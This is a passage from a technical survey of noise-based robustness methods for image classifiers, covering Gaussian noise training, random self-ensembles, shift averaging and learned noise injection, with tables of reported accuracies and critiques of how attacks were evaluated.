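Rusak and colleagues found that results depended heavily on σ and that about 0.5 worked best. Noise this strong is far outside the range where the small-noise formulas apply, so they can't be used to choose σ. A single well-chosen σ was enough, and drawing σ at random from a set of smaller values gave worse results on corruptions other than noise. Rusak and colleagues compared values of σ on the same benchmark they used for their results, which favours their method slightly. An engineer should choose σ on separate images, with the kinds of corruption expected in use.

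The clean half of each batch limits the loss of clean accuracy, which fell only from 76.1% to 75.9%. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, instead trained an Inception v3 network from scratch and added noise to every image, drawing σ uniformly between zero and an upper limit. Their ImageNet results show the effect of stronger noise.

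| Upper limit of σ | Clean test accuracy | Accuracy on noisy training images | Accuracy on noisy test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 75.9% | – | – |
| 0.1 | 75.5% | 89.0% | 73.9% |
| 0.2 | 75.2% | 85.7% | 70.9% |
| 0.4 | 74.2% | 78.3% | 65.2% |
| 0.6 | 73.3% | 71.7% | 59.7% |
| 0.8 | 72.4% | 65.2% | 54.0% |

Falling accuracy on clean held-out images is the clearest sign of too much noise. Accuracy on the training images can be misleading. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.15, Ford and colleagues' network classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. The network had memorised its training images despite the noise.

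The right noise strength also depends on the dataset. An upper limit of 0.4 improved average accuracy on corrupted ImageNet pictures but reduced it on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, where 0.1 worked better. This is probably because larger images have more neighbouring pixels showing the same thing, so a network can average out more of the noise.

### Which corruptions improve

ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, is the standard test for common corruptions. It applies 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. The table compares ordinary training with noise training on selected corruptions, averaged over the five levels. The ImageNet-C figures come from Rusak and colleagues, who used noise with σ = 0.5, and the CIFAR-10-C figures come from Ford and colleagues, who used σ up to 0.1.

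| Corruption | ImageNet-C, ordinary | ImageNet-C, with noise | CIFAR-10-C, ordinary | CIFAR-10-C, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise (grain from low light) | 27% | 59% | 59% | 92% |
| Impulse noise (random faulty pixels) | 24% | 57% | 53% | 82% |
| Pixelation | 45% | 55% | 74% | 89% |
| JPEG compression | 53% | 62% | 77% | 90% |
| Glass blur | 27% | 38% | 51% | 80% |
| Defocus blur | 39% | 47% | 86% | 80% |
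| Motion blur | 39% | 43% | 81% | 72% |
| Snow | 33% | 35% | 83% | 87% |
| Fog | 46% | 44% | 90% | 72% |
| Low contrast | 39% | 39% | 92% | 59% |

On ImageNet-C, average accuracy over all 15 corruptions rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. Much of this gain came from the three noise corruptions, which closely resemble the training noise. Without them, the average rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. On CIFAR-10-C, the average rose from 76.3% to 81.2%, but accuracy on the most severe low-contrast images fell from 86% to 19%.

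*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) explains this pattern by splitting images into coarse and fine detail. Natural photographs contain mostly coarse detail, so Gaussian noise mainly obscures the fine detail, and a network trained with noise learns to rely on coarse patterns. This helps against grain and compression, which damage fine detail, but not against fog and low contrast, which mostly alter coarse patterns. The explanation is incomplete, because blur also removes fine detail, yet noise training reduced accuracy on most kinds of blur on CIFAR-10.

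According to *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021), earlier researchers randomly disturbed the coarse components of training images, and this made accuracy in fog even worse.

JPEG compression can hide the loss of accuracy that noise training causes on some corruptions. The public ImageNet-C images are JPEG files, so they also contain small changes from compression. When Ford and colleagues applied the corruptions directly in memory, noise training lowered accuracy from 60.0% to 54.0% in fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% at low contrast. On the public files, it barely changed accuracy in either condition. Compression can also undo the benefit of noise training. Their noise-trained network correctly classified 57% of images with the most severe Gaussian noise when the noise was applied in memory, but only 10% of the compressed versions, which look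 almost identical to a person.

More elaborate noise adds little over Gaussian noise. Rusak and colleagues trained a second network to generate the pixel noise that most increased the classifier's errors, and trained the classifier against it. Accuracy on corruptions other than noise reached 47.7%, compared with 47.1% after training with Gaussian noise. AugMix, a method that blends several randomly altered versions of each picture, had already reached 50.4%. Gaussian noise is therefore a good first choice for grainy or compressed pictures, while a wider mix of alterations makes more sense when the kind of damage is unknown.

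### Why the gain against attacks is small

Rusak and colleagues also attacked their ResNet-50 with full knowledge of its weights. They used 200-step PGD for ℓ∞ perturbations and, for ℓ2 perturbations, DDN, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation. The adversarially trained network in the table is an existing one they tested for comparison.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack, ℓ2 length 0.12 | Under attack, ℓ∞ size 0.001 |
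|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.3% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| Adversarial | 60.5% | 58.1% | 58.5% |

Training with noise raised accuracy on perturbed images by 8 to 10 points while barely lowering accuracy on clean ones. But the perturbations had an ℓ∞ size of only 0.001, which is a quarter of one brightness step and about 31 times smaller than the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, and the noise-trained network still misclassified most of the perturbed images.

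Ford and colleagues explain the small gain by modelling the decision boundary as flat, at a distance d from an image. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and its standard deviation is σ regardless of the number of pixels. The share of noisy copies that cross the boundary is therefore Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

If a network misclassifies 1% of an image's noisy copies at σ = 0.1, the decision boundary is only 0.23 from the image. On CIFAR-10, a typical noisy copy is about 5.5 from the image, some 24 times farther than the nearest error. Moving the boundary out to 0.5 would require reducing the error rate to about one in 3.5 million. Training for 200 passes uses only 200 noisy copies of each image, so it will almost never include the errors the network would need to correct.

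Real boundaries are curved, but Ford and colleagues found that the distances for most test images were close to this prediction, including for networks trained with noise. In one ImageNet example with σ = 0.08, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda "miniature poodle". The formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. When the attack could target any wrong class, it found an error at 0.024.

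Good accuracy under attack does not guarantee good accuracy on corrupted images either. Rusak and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C and found an average accuracy of 29.1%, ten percentage points lower than with ordinary training. On images corrupted with fog, accuracy was 5.8%, compared with 45.8% with ordinary training.

Liu and colleagues report a larger benefit on CIFAR-10. Under a Carlini-Wagner attack, a VGG-16 network trained with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.05 kept 47.9% accuracy, while an undefended one kept 8.9%. Under a stronger setting of the attack, the figures were 13.5% and 2.2%. However, the noise-trained network also had an upper limit on its activations, so the noise may not account for the whole gain. In a separate comparison, noise layers protected the network less well against weak attacks when they were used only in training than when they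 were kept at prediction time, as in random self-ensembles.

### Calculated noise and faulty arithmetic

In *May the Noise be with you*, Arous, López-Lopera and colleagues (2023) replace random draws of training noise with a formula. They assume Gaussian noise in the first layer and approximate how its mean and variance pass through the network. The loss combines the squared error of the average outputs with the probability that the correct class outscores each other class. At prediction time, the network runs without noise.

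In the approximation, the output variance depends on σ but not on the weights, although a real linear layer multiplies noise by its weights. The formula therefore rewards wide score gaps more than it penalises steep slopes, which makes it closer to a margin loss than to training with real noise.

The evidence for robustness is also limited. Arous and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and attacked them with PGD and FGSM. Accuracy under attack rose with σ, while clean accuracy on MNIST fell. They describe the robustness as similar to that of adversarial training, but their PGD results compare the method only with an undefended network. They did not use AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack, so gradient masking could explain part of the gain.

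In *Faults That Fortify*, Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026) used a graphics card's own arithmetic errors as noise. During training, they lowered the card's supply voltage until it was just high enough to run reliably. At this voltage, the card makes occasional errors, nearly all in the less significant digits of a number. The card ran at normal voltage for prediction. Cutting the voltage from 1.031 to 0.806 volts reduced power by 39%, because most of a chip's power use rises with the square of the voltage.

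Omidi and colleagues trained three networks, LeNet, VGG-6 and MobileNetV3, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and attacked them with 100-step PGD. The networks trained at low voltage were more accurate under attack at every perturbation size except those where both versions had zero accuracy. Low voltage also improved adversarially trained networks. The gain was noticeably smaller for MobileNetV3, the deepest of the three, perhaps because small errors fade as they pass through more layers.

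The researchers call these results preliminary. PGD with 100 steps is a reasonable first test, but it follows gradients, so it can't rule out gradient masking. Bishop's derivation assumes independent noise added to the images, so it doesn't explain the gain from faults that disturb every calculation in training, including the weight updates. A stronger test before using the method would repeat the comparison with AutoAttack and several random seeds, and include ordinary Gaussian noise as a baseline.

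## Averaging noisy predictions in a random self-ensemble

In a random self-ensemble, the noise layers stay active at prediction time, and the class probabilities are averaged over several noisy passes on the same image. An ordinary ensemble averages the outputs of separately trained networks, so it has to store all of them. AlexNet takes up about 240 megabytes, so a hundred such networks would need about 24 gigabytes. A self-ensemble stores only one set of weights, because the noise makes the predictions differ between passes.

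### The procedure

Liu and colleagues put a noise layer before every convolution, including the first, where it acts on the pixels. Each noise layer adds independent Gaussian noise to every value that passes through it. For a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, they used a standard deviation of 0.2 at the input and 0.1 in all later noise layers.

Training changes very little:

1. Take a batch of images and draw fresh noise for every noise layer.
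2. Run the network once and compute the usual cross-entropy loss.
3. Backpropagate through the noisy network and update the weights.

To make a prediction:

1. Run the network n times on the same image, with fresh noise each time.
2. Average the n lists of class probabilities.
3. Choose the class with the highest average.

Training therefore takes about as much computation as usual, but prediction takes n times as much, and the main experiments used n = 50. In an earlier version of the paper, Liu and colleagues reported the same accuracy figures with an input noise of 0.4, so anyone repeating the experiment should treat 0.2 as a starting point and try other values.

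Suppose three passes over a picture of a cat give these probabilities:

| Pass | Cat | Dog | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.05 |

The self-ensemble predicts "cat" because it averages probabilities, which gives more weight to confident passes. A majority vote would predict "dog", because two of the three passes give it a slightly higher probability.

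### Why training on single passes is enough

The network trains on one noisy pass at a time but predicts with an average, so it isn't obvious that training improves the right thing. Jensen's inequality provides the link. Let p be the probability that one noisy pass gives to the correct class, and write E for the average over the noise. The function −log p curves upwards, so

E(−log p) ≥ −log E(p).

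The left side is the loss that training minimises. The right side is the loss of the averaged prediction, which is therefore never larger than the training loss. In the example, the three passes have losses of 0.11, 0.80 and 0.92, which average 0.61. The averaged prediction has a loss of 0.54.

It also follows that the averaged probability of the correct class is at least e raised to the power of minus the average noisy loss. If that loss is below 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, the correct class has an averaged probability above one half, so the ensemble must predict it. Liu and colleagues then replace the correct class with the predicted one. That step only bounds the ensemble's confidence, whether or not its prediction is right, so the useful part of the argument is Jensen's inequality. The argument applies only to unperturbed images.

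The gap between the two sides is roughly the variance of p divided by 2E(p)². Training on single passes therefore also penalises variation in p between passes, so the network learns to make similar predictions under different noise samples.

A network that was not trained with noise performs badly when noise is added. When Liu and colleagues added noise layers to an already trained VGG-16, its accuracy on clean images was only about 20%, even with averaging, compared with 92% for the ordinary network.

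### A smoother function and noisier gradients

Liu and colleagues argue that noise at prediction time should help against attacks because averaging the noisy predictions gives a more stable answer and the randomness disturbs the gradients that an attacker follows. Of these two effects, only the averaging can provide lasting protection.

Suppose a network is wrong only in a thin band of width 0.02 close to an image. Without noise, an attacker who moves the image into the band succeeds. With input noise of standard deviation 0.2, at most about 4% of noisy copies fall inside the band wherever the attacker puts the image, so the average hardly changes. Averaging over Gaussian input noise of standard deviation σ limits the slope of every averaged probability to 1/(σ√(2π)). For σ = 0.2, this is about 2 per unit of ℓ2 length, whatever the weights are. No attack can exceed this limit, but it applies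 to the average over all possible draws, which 50 passes only estimate. Averaging also does not help if the wrong region is wide, because most noisy copies then land in it too.

An attacker can overcome the disturbance to the gradients much more easily, using an existing method and more computing time. The method, expectation over transformation, averages the gradient over m draws. This reduces the random error by a factor of √m, so 100 draws cut it to a tenth.

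The same applies to attackers who see only the outputs. ZOO, a black-box attack, estimates each slope as (f(x + h) − f(x − h))/2h, where h is a tiny change to one pixel value. If the output varies between passes with a standard deviation of 0.1 and h is 0.0001, the random error in this estimate has a standard deviation of about 700, far larger than any real slope. In the earlier version of their paper, Liu and colleagues concluded that ZOO would not converge. But a step of 0.01 reduces the error to about 7, and averaging repeated queries reduces it further. The defender's averaging also helps the attacker, since an output averaged over 50 passes is about seven times less noisy than one from a single pass.

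Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, work through a case in which randomness gives no lasting protection at all. The input is a single number x, distributed normally with standard deviation 1 around +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The undefended classifier uses the sign of x. An attacker may move x by up to ε, and the defence adds Gaussian noise with a mean of 1. Because this noise shifts the inputs, the old decision boundary is in the wrong place until retraining moves it. Their formulas give these figures for ε = 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 1:

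| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, old boundary | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, retrained boundary | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Majority vote over many noisy passes | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, which rises when noise is added and falls back as retraining and voting restore accuracy. But accuracy under attack is lowest with the noise, because the noise itself causes so many errors. A full vote cancels out the noise and recovers the original classifier.

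This example has a single boundary point and no thin bands for averaging to remove. A deep network can gain more, but the gain comes from the averaged function rather than from the randomness, which fades as training makes the network less sensitive to its noise and averaging removes what is left.

### Results under the Carlini-Wagner attack

Liu and colleagues compared their VGG-16 self-ensemble with four other networks on CIFAR-10, including the noise-trained network with capped activations described earlier. The table shows each network's accuracy under a Carlini-Wagner attack, which gets stronger as c increases.

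| c | Undefended | Defensive distillation | FGSM training | Noise in training only | Random self-ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30.38% | 49.88% | 27.00% | 75.06% | 90.00% |
| 0.03 | 8.93% | 17.69% | 9.81% | 47.93% | 86.06% |
| 0.06 | 5.06% | 4.56% | 4.13% | 30.94% | 79.44% |
| 0.1 | 3.56% | 3.13% | 3.69% | 20.69% | 67.19% |
| 0.2 | 2.19% | 1.44% | 1.44% | 13.50% | 34.75% |

The self-ensemble is much more accurate than the other methods in every row, but its accuracy falls by more than half between c = 0.03 and c = 0.2. Some of the methods it was compared with were also weak. For example, the FGSM-trained network was trained on perturbations of 0.1 to 0.3, at least three times the usual limit of 8/255.

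The perturbation size can differ between networks in the same row of the table. The attack minimises the squared length of the perturbation plus c times the margin. If the margin starts at M and falls by s per unit of length, the best perturbation has length cs/2, and it reaches the decision boundary only when c is at least 2M/s². Suppose two networks both have a boundary 0.1 away from an image, but one has M = 10 and s = 100 and the other has M = 1 and s = 10. The attack reaches the first boundary at c = 0.002 and the second at c = 0.02, though a perturbation of the same length fools both networks. Carlini and Wagner avoided this problem by trying many values of c. Training with noise discourages steep slopes, so part of the gap in the table may reflect only the scale of the scores.

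Liu and colleagues also compared the networks by the length of the perturbations. At an average length of 0.21, or about 54/255, the attack fooled the undefended network more than 99% of the time and the self-ensemble about 20% of the time. This is better evidence of a gain, although the length is an average rather than a fixed limit. The method also did best under strong attacks with a ResNeXt network and on STL-10, another ten-class collection of photographs.

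How the attack handled the noise matters more than any of these details. Liu and colleagues state that their attacker knows the randomisation procedure and that they adapted the attack's objective, following a method for attacking ensembles. However, they reported exactly the same accuracies in the earlier version of their paper without describing this change, so it is unclear whether the adapted attack produced the figures in the table. The figures are best read as upper limits, because stronger attacks on random networks can lower them.

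The most demanding comparison was with PGD adversarial training at 8/256. The adversarially trained network was slightly more accurate under attack than the self-ensemble, but took about ten times as long to train. A self-ensemble shifts much of that computation to prediction, since each prediction takes many passes instead of one. For a network that classifies millions of images, adversarial training could easily need less computation overall.

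### How many passes to average

Averaging 50 passes gave about 8 percentage points more accuracy than a single pass under weak attacks, with c below 0.4. When c was above 1, which corresponded to an average perturbation length above 0.93, the single pass was more accurate.

Liu and colleagues suggest that averaging amplifies the prediction that most passes make. A vote of 50 passes is almost always right if each pass has a 70% chance of being right, but almost always wrong if a strong attack lowers that chance to 30%. A single pass would still be right 30% of the time under that attack, but this helps little in practice, because an attacker who can submit the same image three times would fail on all three attempts less than 3% of the time.

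On clean images, accuracy rose quickly with the first few passes and levelled off at about ten. With weaker noise, it levelled off sooner and averaging helped less. An engineer can start with ten passes and add more only if that improves accuracy on held-out images. More noise made the network more robust to strong attacks but reduced its accuracy under weak ones, so the number of passes and the strength of the noise need tuning together.

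### Averaging over shifted images without retraining

Gaussian noise greatly reduces the accuracy of a network that was not trained with it, but moving a photograph by a pixel or two usually does little harm. A defence can therefore average over altered copies of an image without retraining the network. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-Time Transformation Ensembling* (2021) averages the network's outputs over transformed copies. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) averages its internal features instead.

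Stochastic resonance uses added noise to recover detail that rounding would normally destroy. Rounding 0.3 to a whole number always gives 0. Adding random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5 before rounding makes 30% of the results round to 1, so the rounded results average 0.3. Lao, Wu and colleagues, in *Sub-token ViT Embedding via Stochastic Resonance Transformers* (2024), had used this idea to recover fine spatial detail from vision transformers.

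The defence has four steps:

1. Make copies of the image, shifted by every combination of up to d pixels horizontally and vertically. This gives (2d + 1)² copies, or 49 for d = 3.
2. Run each copy through the network up to a chosen layer.
3. Shift each resulting feature map back into line with the original image.
4. Average the aligned maps and run the rest of the network once.

Despite its name, the method is deterministic when it uses the full grid of shifts. It always gives the same prediction for the same image, and an attacker can compute exact gradients through the whole procedure.

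Lao and colleagues added the method to an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacked it at 8/255. In the last column, an image counts only if the network withstands FGSM, 20-step PGD, 100-step PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. The adapted attack accounts for the shifts and the averaging.

| Network | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 85.0% | 46.4% | 45.9% |
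| With averaged outputs | 85.3% | 51.7% | 50.6% |
| With averaged features | 84.9% | 55.2% | 53.7% |
| With averaged features, adapted attack | 84.9% | 52.4% | 51.0% |

The adapted attack removed about a third of the gain, but the self-ensemble kept the other five percentage points with almost no loss of clean accuracy. All four attacks use gradients, so an adapted version of AutoAttack would be a stronger test.

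The explanation for the gain is that averaging partly cancels the changes that a perturbation causes in the copies' features. If the changes in N copies were unrelated, averaging would shrink them by a factor of √N, or to 14% of their size for 49 copies. Lao and colleagues measured the correlation between these changes in a small vision transformer under an adapted attack. The average over pairs of copies ranged from 0.09 to 0.41, depending on the layer. At those correlations, averaging 49 copies would reduce the changes only to between 33% and 65% of their size, assuming they are all equally large. Adding more copies would hardly help, because the part of the change that the copies share does not average out.

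The results for networks without adversarial training probably overstate the benefit of averaging. On ImageNet, averaging with d = 3 raised the accuracy of a small vision transformer from 48.1% to 62.1% at 1/255, and from 4.5% to 25.8% at 8/255. But the attack was weak, since it left the undefended network with 48.1% accuracy at 1/255, whereas AutoAttack had reduced the ordinary Swin Transformer tested by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues to 0.0% at the same perturbation size. On CIFAR-10, the method raised the accuracy of an MLP-Mixer, a network without convolutions or attention, from 0.03% to 65.4% under PGD at 8/255. None of the adversarially trained networks in the same study exceeded 59.0% under PGD. Such a large gain without any robustness training suggests that the attack did not target the averaged network.

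Lao and colleagues argue that adapted attacks are impractical because the memory needed for one ImageNet image rises from 346 megabytes to 10.6 gigabytes. But an attacker doesn't have to hold all 49 copies in memory. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can compute the averaged features first, then backpropagate through one copy at a time. This takes longer but needs little more memory than an ordinary attack.

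In a ResNet-50, averaging after the second residual block gave 24.9% accuracy at 8/255 on ImageNet, compared with 21.8% after the third and 8.5% with no defence. Averaging this early also takes less computation, because the later layers run only once. Shifts worked better than rotations at d = 2 and d = 3, probably because rotating a grid of pixels requires interpolation and the features line up less well afterwards.

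Averaging over shifts also helped with ordinary image corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, it recovered about a fifth of the accuracy that a ResNet-50 had lost to corruptions. For fog, where training with Gaussian noise had lowered accuracy further, it recovered about a third of the loss. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 93.3% to 93.6%. Other methods that average over random changes at prediction time often lower clean accuracy, as *Beyond False Stability* (2026) observes for networks such as CLIP, which match pictures with text. Averaging over shifts is easy to add to an adversarially trained classifier if there is enough compute for the extra passes, because it doesn't change the weights, but the gain to expect is the one measured under the adapted attack.

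## Choosing where the noise goes and how strong it is

Adding noise layers means deciding where to put them, how strong to make the noise and whether its random values should be independent. Liu and colleagues set the noise in their self-ensemble by hand. Newer methods learn the strength during training or fit the noise to the network. Most have higher reported accuracy under attack, but several of the gains were measured using attacks that did not average gradients over the noise, so those gains are probably overstated.

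### Setting the noise by hand

Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared places to add noise in a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Adding noise before every convolution at the strengths Liu and colleagues had used made the network more robust than adding it only at the input or only in the later layers. Raising the input noise from 0.2 to 0.3 did not make up for leaving the other layers without noise. This is likely because a network can learn to filter out noise that enters at a single point, for example by averaging neighbouring pixels.

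The distribution of the noise mattered much less than its size. Adding Gaussian, uniform or Laplace noise inside the network made it about equally robust. This is expected, because a 3-by-3 filter over 64 channels adds up 576 noisy values, and such a sum is close to Gaussian whatever the distribution of its parts.

Changing the noise distribution doesn't stop an attack either. Dziedzic and Krishnan designed adversarial images against a ResNet-18 with Laplace noise at the input, then tested them on the same network with Gaussian noise instead. Accuracy was 23.8%, compared with 92.5% on clean images.

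Weights tolerate far less noise than activations, the values that pass between layers. Weight noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 hardly affected clean accuracy but did not improve robustness. At 0.02, noise added only at prediction time reduced accuracy to chance. Training with the noise restored clean accuracy, and noise of 0.07 improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy somewhat.

Dziedzic and Krishnan point out that activations typically have a standard deviation about ten times that of weights, so the same noise is smaller relative to activations. There are also about ten times as many activations as weights. A convolution applies the same filter everywhere, so an error in one weight recurs across the whole image, while independent activation noise partly averages out.

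A sensible starting point is to measure the standard deviation of each layer's inputs and set the noise level to a fraction of it. Once the noise is about as large as that standard deviation, the network needs to be trained with the noise to reach reasonable accuracy.

### Parametric noise injection

Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, made the strength of the noise relative to each layer and let training choose it. Their formula is

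ṽ = v + αη, with η drawn from a Gaussian of mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

Here v is one value among a layer's weights or activations, or in the input image, and σ is the standard deviation of the values in that group. Each value gets its own fresh draw η, but the whole layer usually shares one learned number α. If a layer's weights have a standard deviation of 0.05 and α is at its starting value of 0.25, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0125. Enlarging all the weights can't make the noise negligible, because doubling them doubles the noise too.

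Ordinary backpropagation gives the gradient for α. It multiplies the slope of the loss with respect to each ṽ in the layer by the corresponding draw η, then adds up the products. Rakin and colleagues applied no weight decay to α because it would pull α towards zero.

Even without weight decay, ordinary training shrinks α. Take a model that predicts wx, with a target y and noise on the weight w. If σ stays fixed, the average squared error is

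(wx − y)² + α²σ²x².

The noise only increases the error, so gradient descent reduces the noise scale α whatever the data. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, α started at 0.25 and ended below 0.01 in every layer.

Adversarial training can favour keeping some noise in the network. Rakin and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on images attacked with seven-step PGD at 8/255, and they kept the noise on while generating the attacks. Less noise lowers the clean loss, but more noise can lower the adversarial loss, because a perturbation found under one set of noise draws is often less harmful under another. α settled between 0.05 and 0.77 in the first five layers and stayed below 0.04 in the others.

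When attacks were generated without noise, α rose to 5.86 in one layer, perhaps because of exploding gradients, and fell below 0.01 in all the others. The table shows the effect on accuracy.

| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, with weight noise | 92.11% | 14.08% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training, no noise | 83.84% | 46.55% | 39.14% |
| Adversarial training, noise left out while generating attacks | 71.00% | 26.34% | 18.11% |
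| Adversarial training, noise throughout | 84.89% | 54.48% | 45.94% |

Learned noise therefore improved accuracy under PGD by 6.8 points over adversarial training alone. In six deeper or wider versions of the network, the gain ranged from 1.4 to 7.7 points.

Most of this gain probably came from misleading the attack. When Rakin and colleagues switched the noise off at prediction time, accuracy under PGD fell to 31.45%, well below that of the network trained without noise, so the learned weights were less robust by themselves. Their attack used single draws of the noise. When Popovic, Paudel and colleagues averaged the gradients over many draws on ImageNet (*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, 2022), the gain under PGD turned into a loss.

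The choice of attack may also explain a disagreement about placement. Rakin and colleagues found that weight noise worked best, giving 45.9% accuracy under PGD, compared with 43.3% to 43.8% for noise at the input or in the activations. Dziedzic and Krishnan used attacks that averaged over the noise, and combined adversarial training with hand-set noise in the activations. In most of their tests, this beat parametric noise injection on the weights. When they tried to learn the strength of the activation noise in a similar way, the noise usually became too weak. Activation noise with a hand-set strength is therefore the better starting point.

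### Keeping learned noise from fading

Four other methods also learn their noise during training:

- Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020), in *Learn2Perturb*, learn a separate noise strength for every activation.
- Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, learn a separate noise strength for every weight.
- Zheltonozhskii, Baskin and colleagues (2020), in *Colored Noise Injection for Training Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, let the noise on different weights vary together.
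- Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2020), in *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, add correlated noise just before the last layer and do without adversarial training.

The table gives their main CIFAR-10 results under PGD at 8/255 (about 9/255 for Adv-BNN). The last column shows how many noise draws the attack averaged over at each step.

| Method | Network | Clean | PGD | Draws averaged |
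|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric noise injection | ResNet-20 | 84.9% | 45.9% | 1 |
| Learn2Perturb | ResNet-20 | 83.6% | 51.1% | 1 |
| Adv-BNN | VGG | 79.7% | 45.4% | 1 |
| Coloured noise injection | ResNet-20 | 78.5% | 48.8% | no averaging reported |
| Weight-covariance alignment | ResNet-18 | 93.2% | 71.4% | 50 |

Learn2Perturb counters the shrinking directly. It alternates between updating the weights with the noise strengths fixed and updating the strengths with the weights fixed. For each strength θ, the loss includes the term

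−γ√θ/τ,

which rewards stronger noise. The constant γ sets the size of the reward. The slope of √θ is 5 at θ = 0.01 but only 1 at θ = 0.25, so the push is greatest where the noise has almost vanished. The divisor τ is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, with one more term for each pass through the data. After 100 passes the reward has shrunk to about a fifth, which lets training settle. A fixed minimum also stops any strength from reaching zero.

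When Jeddi and colleagues averaged gradients over 80 draws in one test, Learn2Perturb still led with 53.3% accuracy, compared with 51.2% for Adv-BNN and 48.7% for parametric noise injection. They did not report the same test for a network trained without noise. Their comparison of network depths is less reliable because it lists exactly 54.62% for both Learn2Perturb and Adv-BNN at three different depths, probably because of a copying error.

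Adv-BNN is an adversarially trained Bayesian neural network. Instead of one fixed number, each weight has a learned mean μ and a learned standard deviation s, and every pass draws a new value. Training adds a penalty for moving away from a chosen starting distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s₀. For one weight, the penalty is proportional to

ln(s₀/s) + (s² + μ²)/(2s₀²) − ½.

The logarithm grows without limit as s approaches zero, so the noise cannot disappear. The method doubles the number of stored parameters. For a stable prediction, 10 to 20 passes are enough.

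On CIFAR-10, Adv-BNN's accuracy under attack was 14 percentage points higher than that of plain adversarial training. A Bayesian network without adversarial training was no more robust than an ordinary one. But the PGD attack drew new weights only once per step and relied on later steps to cancel the errors. This works poorly because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so if noise flips the sign, that pixel moves a full step in the wrong direction.

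Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, attacked Adv-BNN using a gradient averaged over several random draws at every step. On STL-10, with perturbations of 0.035, Adv-BNN's accuracy fell from 37.6% to 30.3%, while a better-tuned adversarially trained network without noise scored 30.6%. At 0.07, Adv-BNN fell from 21.1% to 8.6%, below the 10.8% of the network without noise. Using the averaged attack during training as well raised Adv-BNN's accuracy to 31.2% at 0.035 and 13.4% at 0.07, but Zimmermann cautions that such a small advantage may come from the choice of training settings.

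### Letting the noise values vary together

A covariance matrix describes how strong the noise is on each value and how the noise on different values varies together. For a convolution with 36,864 weights, a full matrix has about 1.4 billion entries. Coloured noise injection avoids storing it by using

Σ = Λ + VVᵀ,

where Λ is diagonal and V has only five columns. This takes about 221,000 numbers. To draw the noise, the software adds independent noise to a random mixture of the five columns.

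Zheltonozhskii and colleagues compared correlated noise with their own run of parametric noise injection. Correlated noise raised accuracy under seven-step PGD by 2.7 points but lowered clean accuracy by 4.4 points. With many more attack steps, accuracy fell to about 33%, so the seven-step figure in the table is too high even for attacks that don't average over the noise.

Weight-covariance alignment starts from a bound for two classes. Suppose the last layer computes the score w · (f(x) + z), where f(x) is the list of activations from the earlier layers and z is the noise. The noise then gives the score a standard deviation of s = √(wᵀΣw). A Gaussian with this standard deviation has a density of at most 1/(s√(2π)). If an attack can move the noiseless score by at most Δ, it can therefore raise the probability of an error by at most

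Δ/(s√(2π)).

Training rewards a larger score variance, wᵀΣw, for every class, while a penalty stops the weights and the noise from growing without limit. Correlated noise can produce a larger score variance than independent noise with the same total variance. For w = (0.6, 0.8) and a total noise variance of 1, the score variance is 0.5 with equal, independent noise on both inputs, 0.64 with all the noise on the second input, and 1 with correlated noise along w.

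However, the bound limits only the difference between clean and attacked error, and noise can shrink that difference by making clean predictions worse. Suppose an image has a margin of 1 and an attack removes all of it. The error rises from 2% to 50% with s = 0.5, and from 31% to 50% with s = 2. The increase is smaller with more noise, but accuracy under attack is the same. Noise helps only if the network also keeps its margins wide.

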